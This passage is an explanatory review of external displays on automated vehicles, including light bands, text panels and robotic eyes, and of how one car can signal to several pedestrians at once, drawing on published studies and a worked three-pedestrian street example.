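# External displays on automated vehicles: who can see them, and how one car can signal to several pedestrians

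## What external displays are for, and why several pedestrians make them harder to design

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, so no driver can nod, wave or make eye contact with a pedestrian. To replace these signals, designers add an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any device the vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. An eHMI may be a strip of lights, a screen, a projector, a loudspeaker or an app on the pedestrian's phone. An external display is a visual eHMI mounted on the body of the vehicle.

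Google filed the first known patent for such a device in 2013, and research increased sharply around 2018. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 and found pedestrians to be by far the most studied road users. Reviews in that literature broadly agree that pedestrians and AVs need some form of interaction, but disagree on whether this requires an added device.

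Much of the early work dealt with one car and one person. Streets usually have more people than that, and a message on a car body reaches everyone who can see it, including people for whom it is wrong.

### How pedestrians read a car with a driver

A pedestrian deciding whether to step out mostly watches how far away the car is, how fast it is coming and whether it is slowing. Researchers use the term "implicit communication" for whatever people infer from a vehicle's motion. Explicit communication covers the horn, a flash of the headlights or a wave.

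Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, counted explicit signals in 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver honked, two flashed their headlights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. The team also questioned some of the pedestrians straight after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% across the three cities reported eye contact. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, had also found explicit communication "rare to non-existent" in video of busy traffic.

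AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) report in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* that 66% of survey respondents said they try to make eye contact with the driver before crossing. The researchers then showed respondents photographs of a car 5 to 30 m away in nine lighting conditions, and asked one group whether they could see a driver and another where the driver was looking. In 91% of answers at 15 m, viewers said they could not tell where the driver was looking. In 90% of answers at 25 m, they said they could not tell whether anyone was in the seat. A car at 20 mph covers 30 m in a little over three seconds, less time than pedestrians normally accept for crossing, so AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that most people decide before they can see the driver. Photographs on a home monitor may understate what a person at the kerb can see. The argument also applies to cars still approaching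 at speed, not to a car that has almost stopped a few metres away.

There is evidence that a driver's look matters when pedestrians can see it. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), 1,835 people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They felt safe more of the time when the driver made eye contact. This does not contradict the street counts, because the experiment measured how safe people felt in front of a screen. The street counts also come from roads with a 50 km/h limit, and Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower streets, at close range, and in deadlocks where each party waits for the other.

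Most of the cues pedestrians use are therefore still available when a car has no driver. In Wizard-of-Oz studies, a hidden person drives a car that looks driverless. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that pedestrians in several of these studies still relied on distance, speed and deceleration. AlAdawy and colleagues describe two such experiments with different outcomes. In one, most pedestrians managed to decide from the vehicle's behaviour alone, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed the missing driver. In the other, which used a dummy steering wheel, many said they would not cross without some confirmation that they had been seen.

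Automation removes the occasional glance or wave that a driver uses to settle a doubtful case. The driver directs that glance or wave at one person, and a bystander can often see that it was meant for somebody else. A lamp on a bumper doesn't show which pedestrian its signal is for.

### Devices, places and messages

Designers have tried most of the obvious substitutes. The examples below come mainly from two surveys of the field, *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) and *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024). The right-hand column gives the number of studies that Tran and colleagues (2026) counted in the wider category each device belongs to.

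| Kind of eHMI | Example | Studies, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Light band | Nissan IDS Concept (2015): lights around the body follow a pedestrian's position | 163 (all light signals) |
| Text or icon panel | Drive.ai vans (2018): panels on the bonnet, sides and rear, with 20 different messages | 153 (all screens and panels) |
| Artificial eyes | Jaguar Land Rover's Virtual Eyes (2018): eyes on the vehicle simulate eye contact | 47 (all human-like features) |
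| Sound | Volvo 360c (2018): a directional warning for a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly | 44 |
| Road projection | Mercedes-Benz F015 (2015): a pedestrian crossing drawn in light on the road ahead | 37 |
| Phone | A 2018 research prototype: the phone relays the message "I can see you" | 27 (all worn or carried devices) |
| Kerb light | Smart Curbs: LEDs in the kerb give crossing instructions according to where the pedestrian stands | 15 (all roadside devices) |

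The communication locus is where the message appears. It can be the vehicle, the road infrastructure or the pedestrian's own device. Projections are harder to classify. Tran and colleagues (2024) count them with the vehicle, because the light comes from the vehicle and conveys its intention, while Dey and colleagues put them in a separate category.

A vehicle-centred message, such as "Braking", describes what the car is doing, and the pedestrian has to work out how to respond. A pedestrian-centred message, such as "Walk", tells the pedestrian what to do. Researchers also call these allocentric and egocentric messages, respectively. *Are eHMIs always helpful* (2026) still uses these terms, and compares both types with no eHMI at all on multi-lane streets. People tend to understand "Walk" faster, but a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and much of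 the research literature advise against instructions because an AV can't control the traffic around it.

Abstract lights make it harder to keep vehicle-centred messages distinct from instructions to pedestrians. Dey and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may take a signal meant to show that the car is yielding as an invitation to cross.

Whether people know that a message is for them is a separate matter, which Dey and colleagues call clarity of recipients. To judge it, they imagined standing among many others on a busy road and asked whether they could be absolutely sure that the message was for them. A name, a message on a phone, or a crossing projected exactly in front of one person would meet this test. They also borrowed terms from computer networks. A broadcast goes to everyone nearby, a unicast to one road user, and a multicast to several specific road users. Both unicasts and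 multicasts can leave people unsure who the recipient is. Researchers raise this uncertainty more often than any other problem in the literature on scaling up these interfaces.

### One car, three pedestrians

An AV drives along a two-way street with no traffic lights. Pedestrian A stands at the kerb, wanting to cross, and the AV begins to brake for A. Pedestrian B stands on the same kerb, 10 m closer to the approaching AV. Pedestrian C waits on the opposite side. The three do not know each other and each decides separately, so they are co-located pedestrians, meaning people near the same vehicle who are not together. A human-driven car approaches in the other lane and briefly hides the lower half of the AV from C.

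Suppose the AV shows "Walk" on a panel at the front. This is sound advice for A once the car has nearly stopped, provided the other lane is clear. B sees the same word, but the AV will pass B before it stops. If the AV slows at a steady 3 m/s² and stops 2 m short of A, it has 8 m of braking left when it draws level with B. Its speed at that point is the square root of 2 × 3 × 8, about 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h, so B could obey the panel and step in front of a car moving at that speed.

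The second car is the problem for C, who must cross its lane first. Its driver may not intend to stop, and the AV cannot make that car stop, even if it has detected it.

The message "Braking" avoids these errors because it is true for A, B and C and instructs nobody. But it leaves out where the AV will stop, which is what each of them most needs to know. A cannot tell whether the AV will stop before the crossing point or only slow down. B may assume it will stop before reaching B. C learns that the AV is slowing, but not for whom, and learns nothing about the lane in between. All three still have to watch the AV's motion, as they would without a display.

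It isn't clear that rewording the message would help. "Stopping for you" would partly replace the driver's glance, but A, B and C could each think "you" meant them. A line projected on the road at the stopping point would give B more information, if B could see it.

The three also see different amounts of the car. A can see a panel on the grille, but B loses sight of it as the AV draws level, and C can see it only when the second car is out of the way. Moving the panel to the side would help B. Research summarised in *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2025) suggests that pedestrians can see the sides of a car most consistently, but tend to look at the bumper, the windscreen and the wheels. A designer who wants one display to serve all three pedestrians has to account for both which parts of the car they can see and which parts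 they tend to look at.

### What designers had proposed by 2019

Dey and colleagues give the best overview of how the field had dealt with this. They collected 70 eHMI concepts from before June 2019, drawn from academic papers, patents, carmakers' show cars and informal designs, and classified each along 18 dimensions. The interface was on the vehicle in 62 of the concepts (89%), and only on the vehicle in 52. The most common design was a one-dimensional light bar, used in 25 concepts. Forty-seven concepts used broadcast signals alone. Most of the 70 announced what the vehicle was about to do, although 29% gave advice or instructions such as "Walk".

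The researchers also graded what they called communication resolution, which is how clearly a road user among others, who may have different intentions or a different right of way, can tell whom the message is for and whether it is safe to proceed. Only nine concepts (13%) earned the top grade, and none of them used a light band or text panel alone. According to the coding tables, five used a device that the pedestrian carries or wears, two projected onto the road from the car, and one changed the road surface itself. The ninth was AEVITA, an experimental vehicle from 2012 with human-like visual features and speech.

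These grades relied heavily on judgement. Many of the concepts existed only as drawings or promotional films, so the coders had to guess how they would behave in traffic. The coders gave AEVITA the top grade for resolution even though they marked its recipient as unclear on another dimension. The count of nine is therefore a rough measure of how few designers had addressed the problem.

Dey and colleagues judged that 52 concepts could serve an unlimited number of road users, mostly because those concepts showed everybody the same thing. They saw a trade-off in which concepts that addressed particular people more precisely could address fewer people at once. Phones, wearables and smart roads appeared to avoid this trade-off, but smart roads need large-scale deployment before they work.

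Testing lagged further behind than design. Only 20 of the 70 concepts had been evaluated, each time with a single AV and a single other road user, so none of the evaluations could show what B or C would do. Colley, Walch and Rukzio (2020), in *Unveiling the Lack of Scalability in Research on External Communication*, found the same gap in a different sample, where only three of 38 publications involved more than one pedestrian, real or simulated. They use "scalability" to mean a concept's ability to work with varying numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. The gap has since narrowed. Tran and colleagues (2026) counted 43 studies, the earliest from 2019, that deal with several pedestrians or several vehicles.

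Researchers and carmakers have taken four positions on what to do about A, B and C. The first is to put a simple vehicle-centred signal where everybody around the car can see it, and let each pedestrian judge what it means for them. The second is to aim the signal, using eyes, directed lights or projections, so that A receives it and B and C can tell it is not for them. The third is to move the message from the car to phones, glasses or the kerb, so that each person can have their own. The fourth is to add no display. Supporters of the fourth think a car that brakes early and visibly already gives pedestrians what they need.

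## The case for displays that everyone around the vehicle can see

The simplest way to deal with A, B and C is to show them all the same true statement about the vehicle, without trying to tell them apart. Brake lights already do this by showing every driver behind that a car is slowing, without telling any of them to brake.

With a display that everyone around the vehicle can see, the AV doesn't have to work out which pedestrian wants to cross or show which one it is addressing. Pedestrians don't need a phone, and the city doesn't need new kerbs. If the message is true for everyone who sees it, a bystander who takes it literally comes to no harm.

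The same display could also serve people who are not on foot. *External HMI for Automated Vehicles* (Gao and Martens, 2022) argues for one interface that all road users can understand, rather than a separate one for each group. That standard is hard to meet because drivers have to read the display while driving, often from further away than a pedestrian and through a windscreen that may reflect glare.

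Studies of light bands usually define a pulsing band as "I am yielding", but a car yields to a particular person. On the street described earlier, the AV yields to A and not to B, so that message isn't true for everyone who sees it. "Slowing" is true for everyone but, like "Braking", leaves open whether the car will stop. The most useful statement that is true for all three pedestrians is probably "coming to a stop", shown only when the car is going to stop.

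### Bands, panels and roof displays

A light band is a strip of LEDs, usually behind a translucent cover. Software can make the whole band pulse or move a lit segment along it. The band shows no words, so children and people who don't read the local language can use it once they learn what the pulse means.

Words and symbols need a panel. An LED matrix forms characters from separate points of light. It can be very bright, but it is coarse, so it suits a short word or a plain symbol. An LCD panel shows finer detail, but its backlight must be strong enough for the display to be readable in sunlight. Either type can go in the grille or a door. The windscreen is a more difficult location. Dey and colleagues point out that a display there can block the view of the occupants and of the cameras that often sit behind the mirror.

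In one survey of 70 display concepts, 20 used the windscreen, 12 the bumper, 11 the grille and 11 the roof. Only eight used the sides and five the rear. Most concepts broadcast their message, but few did so in every direction.

A band around the whole body can cover the remaining directions, and several recent experimental designs use one. Another option is a roof-mounted cylinder with LEDs around its outer surface. The cylinder stands above most parked cars, but any one person sees less than half of it, so the message has to repeat around it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also uses a roof display.

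The AV can also show the same message on several panels. The *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* simulated 15 vehicles and recommended pairs of forward-facing surfaces, such as the windscreen and the front wings. Thirty-one of the 70 earlier concepts had two or more displays, though these did not always show the same message. Repeating a message gives pedestrians more chances to see it, but several lit panels can be distracting.

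### Built in or bolted on

An embedded display is built into the vehicle's body, such as LEDs behind the bumper skin or a panel that replaces the grille. An attached display is a separate unit fixed to the roof, bonnet or door.

Embedding the display in the bodywork gives the designer more surface and is the natural way to build a continuous band. But the display must then follow the shape of the car. A rigid flat panel won't bend around a front wing, so the designer needs flexible strips or many small modules, and text on a curved surface faces away from some of the people trying to read it. Doors break the band into sections. Bumpers take most of the minor knocks in city driving, and replacing a cracked one may mean replacing the display too.

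A bolted-on unit can be flat or cylindrical whatever the shape of the car. A mechanic can replace it without touching the bodywork, and operators can fit it to cars they already own. But there are few places to put one, it adds height or drag, and it is more exposed to weather, vandalism and low branches. Operators converting existing cars therefore have good reason to bolt a unit on, while a carmaker developing a new model can design the display into the body.

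Behavioural experiments offer little help in weighing these ordinary engineering considerations. Researchers usually draw the display onto a photograph or video, or build it in virtual reality, so the experiments don't reveal problems such as cracked bumpers and dirty panels.

### Testing a band on all four sides

Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested a cyan band that ran along all four sides of the AV and pulsed when the AV was giving way. In virtual reality, 40 participants each took the part of a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, with and without the band. Nobody told them what the band meant.

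As pedestrians, the participants stood beside a two-lane road while AVs and human-driven cars went past, until an AV in the near lane stopped for them. Cars in the far lane did not stop. In some trials other pedestrians stood about 8 m away, and in others a cyclist rode across the participant's path.

The band improved the ratings in all three roles. On a scale from −3 to 3, average perceived safety was 1.62 with the band and 0.64 without it. Participants also found the AV easier to understand, with an average rating of 3.93 out of 5 with the band and 3.11 without it.

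The band's effect on behaviour was more mixed. Pedestrians did not step into the road significantly sooner. Drivers, who met the AV at a junction where every vehicle had to wait for another, moved off about 1.3 seconds sooner. Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer to enter the junction. They also looked at the AV more when it had the band, except when there were bystanders on the pavement, so they may have spent some of the extra time working out what the light meant.

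Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this, but the experiment did not test a band on the front alone, so it can't show what the side and rear lights added. The AV also gave way to the participant in every trial, so no participant was in B's situation, watching the band pulse for somebody else.

### Why "Walk" is clearer and guidance still avoids it

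The main objection to vehicle-centred messages is that people find them harder to use. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, compared six messages on the bumper of a car in a still photograph. Two instructed the pedestrian, two described the car, and the other two, "Go" and "Stop", could be read either way. Participants saw the statement "I can cross", then the photograph, and pressed a key for yes or no as fast as they could. In two thirds of the trials they also had to remember two or five digits, to imitate the mental load of real traffic.

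The researchers tested 165 master's students and excluded 62 who repeatedly answered too early or too late, many of them because they had misunderstood the task. The other 103 rated the clarity of each message from 0 to 10.

| Message | Refers to | Mean clarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| DON'T WALK | Pedestrian | 9.05 |
| WALK | Pedestrian | 8.74 |
| DRIVING | Vehicle | 7.60 |
| BRAKING | Vehicle | 7.19 |
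| GO | Either | 6.66 |
| STOP | Either | 5.75 |

Eisma and colleagues also measured how far people agreed on what to do. They took the percentage who answered "yes", found its distance from 50, and doubled it, so an even split scores 0% and unanimity scores 100%. When participants had no digits to remember, 99% answered that they could not cross when they saw "DON'T WALK", a score of 98%. The two instructions produced the most agreement and, without the memory task, the fastest answers. "BRAKING" and "STOP" produced the slowest answers and the least agreement. Remembering digits hardly changed people's decisions but made them answer sooner, perhaps because they wanted to type the digits before forgetting them.

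Part of the explanation may be that people find it easier to read a message from their own point of view. Most participants took "GO" as permission to cross and "STOP" as an order to wait, although either word could have described the car. But perspective can't be the whole explanation, because "DRIVING" and "BRAKING" both describe the car, and "DRIVING" did better on speed and agreement. A pedestrian has only one sensible choice when a car is driving on, but a car can brake for many reasons and may not stop.

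Eisma and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AVs should perhaps not display "WALK", because of the dangers that B and C face. Other researchers add that a company could face legal trouble if someone followed its car's instruction and was hit. The experiment measured how clear the message was to a single reader, the person it was meant for. "WALK" was rated highly because it was clear, but that clarity also makes B more likely to follow an instruction meant for someone else.

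Eisma and colleagues propose "SAFE TO CROSS" as an alternative for cases where the AV can determine confidently from its sensors that the whole crossing is safe. This works for C only if the AV can predict what the other car's driver will do, and for B only if the AV can tell that crossing is safe from B's position too.

The photographs probably made "BRAKING" look worse than it would on a street, where people can see the car slow down. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) tested messages on a moving vehicle in virtual reality, where 32 people crossed a road after an AV stopped for them. Measured from when the AV began to slow, they took an average of 7.10 seconds to step out when it had no visual signal and 6.36 seconds when it had a pulsing light strip. The average was 6.03 seconds when a panel also showed "SLOWING" and then "STOPPED",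 and 6.09 seconds when the panel instead showed a standing figure and then a walking one.

The walking figure resembles a pedestrian signal, and Eisma and colleagues class such symbols as pedestrian-centred. But it gave no advantage over words that only described the car. This result is some of the best evidence for the broadcast approach, because vehicle-centred wording may put pedestrians at little or no disadvantage once the car is visibly slowing.

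### Adding detail as the car gets closer

A display can start with a general signal and add detail later. Pedestrians tend to look at the bumper or grille of a distant car and at the windscreen of a near one. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) describes an experiment based on this habit. When the car was 60 m from the pedestrian, a light bar on its bumper began to pulse to show that it would yield. From 25 m, the windscreen lit up as well. In one version, a lit segment moved across the glass to match the pedestrian's position. In another, a bar grew outwards from the centre and filled the windscreen as the car came to rest.

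The researchers filmed a real car approaching at 50 km/h and added the lights afterwards. They explained each display to 24 people, who then watched the videos and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how willing they were to cross. Willingness dropped as the car approached, but it dropped less with a display, and least with the moving segment. The filling bar did no better than the bumper light alone until the last second before the car stopped. Everyone saw the videos without a display first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

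In other videos, the car slowed to 20 km/h and then drove past. Without a display, people became more willing to cross as it slowed, then abruptly changed their minds. With a steady bumper light, which they knew meant that the car would not yield, their willingness stayed low. This broadcast signal prevented a mistake that the car's motion had otherwise caused, and it would have been equally true for anyone else on the pavement.

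The filling bar suits a broadcast display better than the moving segment does, because the AV will stop at the same moment for A, B and C. Two participants doubted that the segment would be clear on a busy street with other pedestrians around.

### Marking the people the car has detected

The moving segment is one of a group of designs that mark detected people on a strip or ring. Everyone can see the marks, and each shows the direction of a person the car has detected. Dey and colleagues judged that 13 of their 70 concepts could address several people but not an unlimited number, and gave these tracking lights as examples.

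The number of separate marks a strip can show has no fixed maximum, because it depends on where people stand. Suppose a strip 1.4 m wide represents the 180° in front of the AV, and that A and B stand 3 m to the side of the car's centre line. When the AV is 30 m from A and 20 m from B, they are less than 3° apart as seen from the car, so their marks would be about 2 cm apart on the strip and would look like one light from the pavement. When the AV is 15 m from A and 5 m from B, the gap grows to about 15 cm. The marks separate only when B has little time left to use them. C, on the opposite side of the road, would have a distinct mark much earlier.

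A mark also doesn't show what the car will do about the person it has detected, which may explain why the evidence on marks conflicts. Before their main experiment, Xu and colleagues showed six designs to focus groups of 12 people, including deaf and hard-of-hearing people, researchers and a designer. A windscreen mark that pointed towards the pedestrian ranked last, averaging 5.5 out of 6, and a light band ranked first, averaging 2.25. A similar mark did best in the slider experiment, but it was paired with a pulsing bumper light that showed the car was yielding.

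*CommDisk* (2021) takes the combination further with a 360° design that shows the vehicle's intention, the people it has detected and its path. The rationale is that none of the three is clear enough alone. The design could give B the missing information about where the AV is heading, but pedestrians would have much more to read.

### Adding sound

A visual display doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere or can't see. Sound spreads in every direction and can reach C even when another car hides the AV. Only 20 of the 70 early concepts used sound.

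Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal eHMIs*, tested a pulsing light band, a repeating bell and a hum that fell in pitch as the car slowed. Twenty-nine people watched videos with every combination of the three, including none, and used a slider to show how willing they were to cross. When the car yielded, any signal worked better than no signal, but no combination worked significantly better than another. Some participants found the combinations overwhelming.

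So sound may add little for a sighted person who is already watching the car. The experiment can't show how much it would help anyone else, because all the participants had normal or corrected vision and stood in a quiet room watching one car on an empty road. With several AVs on a street, a pedestrian would also have to work out which one was ringing.

Speech is more specific than a bell, but pedestrians must understand the language, and traffic noise easily drowns it out. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind and partially sighted people preferred speech to other sounds. In their own experiment, half of the 32 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and most of those wore their usual hearing aids or implants. In half of the conditions, the AV announced that it was slowing and then that it had stopped.

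Speech raised average trust from 3.74 to 4.08 out of 5 and made people feel safer, but it did not make them step out sooner. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated the need for visual signals at 6.44 out of 7 and the need for sound at 4.31, though their ratings for sound varied widely. They looked at the AV for 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32 for hearing participants. Hearing loss may not be the only reason, since they were also older, with an average age of 46 compared with 26.

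People in the focus groups wanted sound and more than one visual signal. A colour-blind person could rely on a word or symbol, and someone with dyslexia could rely on the light. If one display broke, the other would still work. A broadcast display can offer all of these signals at once, as long as they carry the same message.

### What A, B and C would see

Suppose the AV has a light band around its body, a second band on the roof, and panels on the front and both sides. While it brakes to a stop, the bands pulse and the panels show "STOPPING". Once it has stopped, the bands glow steadily and the panels show "STOPPED".

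Pedestrian A sees the front panel and the pulsing band, and watches the car slow down. When the panel changes, A knows the near lane is clear to cross, as long as the AV remains stopped. A still has to check the other lane.

B sees the same word and the same pulse. If the AV brakes from 50 km/h at the steady 3 m/s² used earlier, the signal has been on for about 2.3 seconds when the car draws level with B, still moving at 25 km/h, and the car takes another 2.3 seconds to stop. The side panel shows "STOPPING" throughout, which correctly warns B that the car has not yet stopped. But B may already have stepped out, expecting the AV to stop sooner. A filling bar would help B judge when the car will stop, but B would still have to use the car's speed to work out where.

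C loses sight of the side panel and the lower band when the human-driven car passes, but can probably still see the roof. If the AV also has a bell, C can hear it. Neither signal helps C judge what the human-driven car will do.

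## The case for signals aimed at one person: eyes, directed lights and road projections

When a band pulses for everybody, B has to work out that the AV is stopping for A. A driver could settle this by looking at A, and only A, to say "I have seen you". Supporters of directed signals think an AV should be able to address individuals in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people don't assume an undirected light is meant for them. Tran and colleagues describe a study of light signals in a shared space, where cars and pedestrians use the same surface. Most participants noticed the signal but did not think it was for them, even though the scene contained only one pedestrian.

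An AV can signal to one pedestrian by turning a pair of artificial eyes toward them, shining a lamp only in their direction, or projecting light onto the road where they are about to walk. Of these, the eyes most closely imitate a human driver looking at the pedestrian.

### What the eyes signal

In most eye designs, eyes turned towards a pedestrian mean that the AV has detected that person and will stop, while eyes turned elsewhere mean that the pedestrian should wait. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) uses this code for animated eyes on a screen and compares them with a red and green light strip and with no display.

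The code uses one signal to show both whether an AV has detected B and whether it intends to stop for B, but an AV may detect B without intending to stop. A human driver in that position might well look at B and drive on. Under the code, the eyes have to point away, so B can't tell whether the car has detected them. B should wait in both cases, so the ambiguity does no harm until there is a second pedestrian, when the eyes may also turn away from B to signal to that person.

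Large eyes on a car may be easier to read than a driver's. From 15 m away, AlAdawy's respondents mostly could not tell where a driver was looking, and Physics World's *Cars with robotic eyes could make pedestrians safer* points out that some people can't see such fine detail.

### Why a drawn eye seems to look at everyone

Suppose a flat panel shows eyes with the pupils in the middle. Someone standing off to the side sees the picture squeezed horizontally, but each pupil is still in the middle of the white, as it would be if a real person were looking straight at them. The eyes in portraits seem to follow visitors around a room for the same reason. A, B and C could each think the eyes on the panel are looking at them. If the software moves the pupils to the left, all three see eyes looking off to one side, so the picture singles out none of them.

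A ball with a pupil on its surface avoids this problem because it looks different from each position. When the ball turns towards pedestrian A, A sees the pupil in the centre, B sees it nearer the edge, and C may see mostly white.

The difference still has to be large enough to notice. If an eyeball is 30 cm across, turning it from A to B moves the pupil only about 7 mm when the AV is 30 m from A and 20 m from B. At B's distance, that is close to the smallest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. When the AV is 15 m from A and 5 m from B, the pupil moves about 5 cm, which B can easily see. So B can tell that the eyes are on A only once the AV is close, much as with the marks on a light strip. C could tell much sooner, because the eyes have to turn across the road to reach C.

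### How the car picks a person and turns the eyes

In *Development of Eye-movement Control in Self-driving Cars*, Qian, Wu and colleagues describe a working system that they built at the University of Tokyo and showed on a real car at CEATEC 2022, a Japanese electronics fair. A camera on the front of the car films the scene, and a neural network finds the people in it. Another program estimates each person's pose, including head position and whether the person is waving. The software queues the people, nearest first, and converts the position of the first person's head in the picture into an angle. Two motors then turn each eye, a black plastic ball under a clear dome.

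The eyes stay on the nearest person for up to five seconds at a time. The software also favours people who are walking towards the car, moving fastest or waving at it.

The conversion from picture position to eye angle is linear, so the eyes turn half their maximum angle for a head halfway between the centre and the edge of the picture. This is a slight simplification, because with an ordinary lens that covers 90°, the person would be at 26.6° and the eyes would turn only 22.5°. At 3.5 m, they would point about 25 cm to one side of the person's head.

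Qian and colleagues improved an earlier version of the eyes that took three to five seconds to react, about as long as a car needs to brake from 50 km/h. They cut the delay to 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in good light, and to around 0.8 seconds when the eyes have to move a lot between many people. The old eyes also snapped back to the centre whenever the camera lost its target, whereas the new ones hold their position for a few frames while the software searches for the person again.

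Another fault was that both eyes received the same angle, so they always pointed in parallel. If the eyes are mounted 1 m apart, their lines of gaze are then also 1 m apart, and people standing in different places could each believe that the car was looking at them. The new version estimates the person's distance and turns the eyes inwards so that their lines of gaze meet there. With that spacing, each eye turns in by about 9° for a person 3 m straight ahead, but by only 1° at 30 m. Test participants reported a clearer sense of being watched than with the old system.

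The prototype works only at close range. Beyond 3.5 m, people had trouble noticing that the eyes were pointed at them. Closer than 75 cm, the eyes could not turn far enough, because each can turn at most 45° in any direction. Qian and colleagues tested the detector with one to eight people and found more errors when there were more than six. In a crowd, they would switch the eyes off or use a different eHMI.

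These limits would rule the prototype out for A. If A stands 3 m to the side of the car's centre line, the eyes can't point at A once the car is less than 3 m short of A, and the car stops 2 m short. Even if the 3.5 m range is measured along the road, the eyes can work for only half a metre, which the braking car covers in about 0.2 seconds, less than the delay. Bigger eyes with a wider swing would work better. The team plans to try the system on small driverless carriers on pavements and indoors, which suits its present range.

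### What the experiments found

Takeo Igarashi's group at the University of Tokyo has run most of the experiments on cars with eyes that turn. The first was reported in *Eyes on a car* (Chang, Toda and colleagues, 2017). In virtual reality, participants decided whether to cross in front of an approaching car, which either was ordinary or had eyes that turned to them when it was going to stop. They made the correct decision sooner when the car had eyes, and felt safer when the eyes looked at them.

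A later experiment by the group tested whether eyes would stop people in a hurry from taking risks. According to the University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022), the team fitted two large remote-controlled eyes to a golf cart and covered its windscreen so that the cart seemed to have no driver. They filmed it with 360° cameras because stepping in front of a moving cart would have been dangerous for participants. Nine women and nine men, aged 18 to 49, watched the recordings in virtual reality and made 40 decisions each, with three seconds per decision.

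The cart, with or without eyes, either stopped or kept going. The eyes pointed at the participant if the cart was going to stop and away if it was not. The researchers counted two kinds of error: crossing when the cart would not stop and waiting when it would.

Without the eyes, the men often crossed when they should have waited, while the women more often waited when they could have crossed. The eyes reduced each group's error. PowerNation's *Adding Giant Robotic Eyes to Self-Driving Cars Makes Them Safer* reports that the eyes cut the men's unsafe crossings by 64% and had no effect on the women. The second claim matches the university's account only if it refers to unsafe crossings. The researchers had not expected a difference between men and women, and groups of nine are too small to establish one.

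The experiment also favoured the eyes because they always correctly indicated what the cart would do, while the cart without eyes gave participants no equivalent cue. The results therefore show that people can use a gaze to decide whether to cross, but a reliable lamp or word might have helped them just as much. Some participants found the eyes cute, while others found them creepy or scary.

*I am going this way* (Gui, Toda and colleagues, 2022) used the eyes for a different purpose, to show where the car was heading. A turn signal can show left or right, but not which of two roads on the left the car will take. In virtual reality, participants could tell five directions apart using the eyes, with fewer errors and in less time than with turn signals. Turn signals were probably less accurate partly because they have only three states (left, right and off) and can't represent five directions.

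Using gaze to show the car's direction conflicts with using it to tell pedestrians they can cross. When an AV is about to turn into a side road that a pedestrian is about to cross, eyes that show the car's direction point towards the pedestrian because the car is heading that way. The same gaze would mean that it is safe to cross if the eyes showed whom the car had detected and would stop for. A car could use both codes only if pedestrians had another way to tell which one applied.

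All of these results come from virtual reality. *A Field Study on Pedestrians’ Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes* (Gui, Toda and colleagues, 2023) examined how people react outdoors to a real car fitted with physical eyes. The researchers drove the car around a public open space and turned its eyes toward pedestrians without any prior explanation. They then gave the pedestrians a questionnaire and sorted the answers into themes. They aimed to generate hypotheses, so the study can't show whether the eyes changed anyone's decision to cross.

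The group's most relevant work for A, B and C concerns taxis. In *"Text + Eye" on Autonomous Taxi to Provide Geospatial Instructions to Passenger*, Gui, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) address a weakness of text, which can state an intention clearly but can't easily indicate a particular person or place. Their car had a text display for the message and robotic eyes to indicate the person or place it concerned. Participants watched life-size projected video of the car, and the combination increased the rate of successful pick-ups. Unlike a pedestrian at the kerb, a passenger waiting for a taxi already expects it to look for them. But the same combination could be used at crossings, with a panel that shows "STOPPING" and eyes that indicate which pedestrian the car is stopping for.

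### One pair of eyes and three pedestrians

A single pair of eyes can point at only one pedestrian at a time, so the Tokyo system points them at each pedestrian in turn. The team's Japanese poster, *無人自動運転車における複数歩行者に向けた視線制御*, gives an example with two pedestrians, in which the eyes point at the nearer one for up to five seconds and then at the other.

On the street described earlier, this rule would point the eyes at the wrong person. The AV is braking for A, but B is 10 m closer, so the eyes turn to B first. Under the crossing code, B would take this as permission to step in front of a car that passes at 25 km/h. The eyes would move to A only when the AV had almost passed B or after five seconds, which is longer than the 4.6 seconds the AV takes to stop from 50 km/h.

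The remedy is to let the driving software choose the target, so that the eyes turn to the person the AV is stopping for. The poster lists a connection to the car's recognition system as future work. With the eyes aimed this way, B would see them pointing past B, at least at close range. C would see them turned away and would probably wait even though the AV is going to stop, a mistake that is safe but wastes C's time.

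To signal to C as well, the AV has to turn its eyes away from A, which in this code means "wait", even though A may have just stepped off the kerb. The problem gets worse with more people. If the eyes look at each person for five seconds, the sixth would wait 25 seconds for a first look.

Drivers also have only one pair of eyes, but they can signal to several pedestrians in turn because a glance doesn't have to last. Once A has caught the driver's eye, A expects the driver to remember, and doesn't think the driver has changed their mind when they check the mirror. Pedestrians might learn to trust an AV in the same way, especially if a light band kept pulsing while the eyes moved. The eyes would then show only that the AV had detected someone, and the band would show that it was stopping. But this would be much like a broadcast signal, because B would also see the band and the eyes would look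 at B too.

### Adding extra eyes

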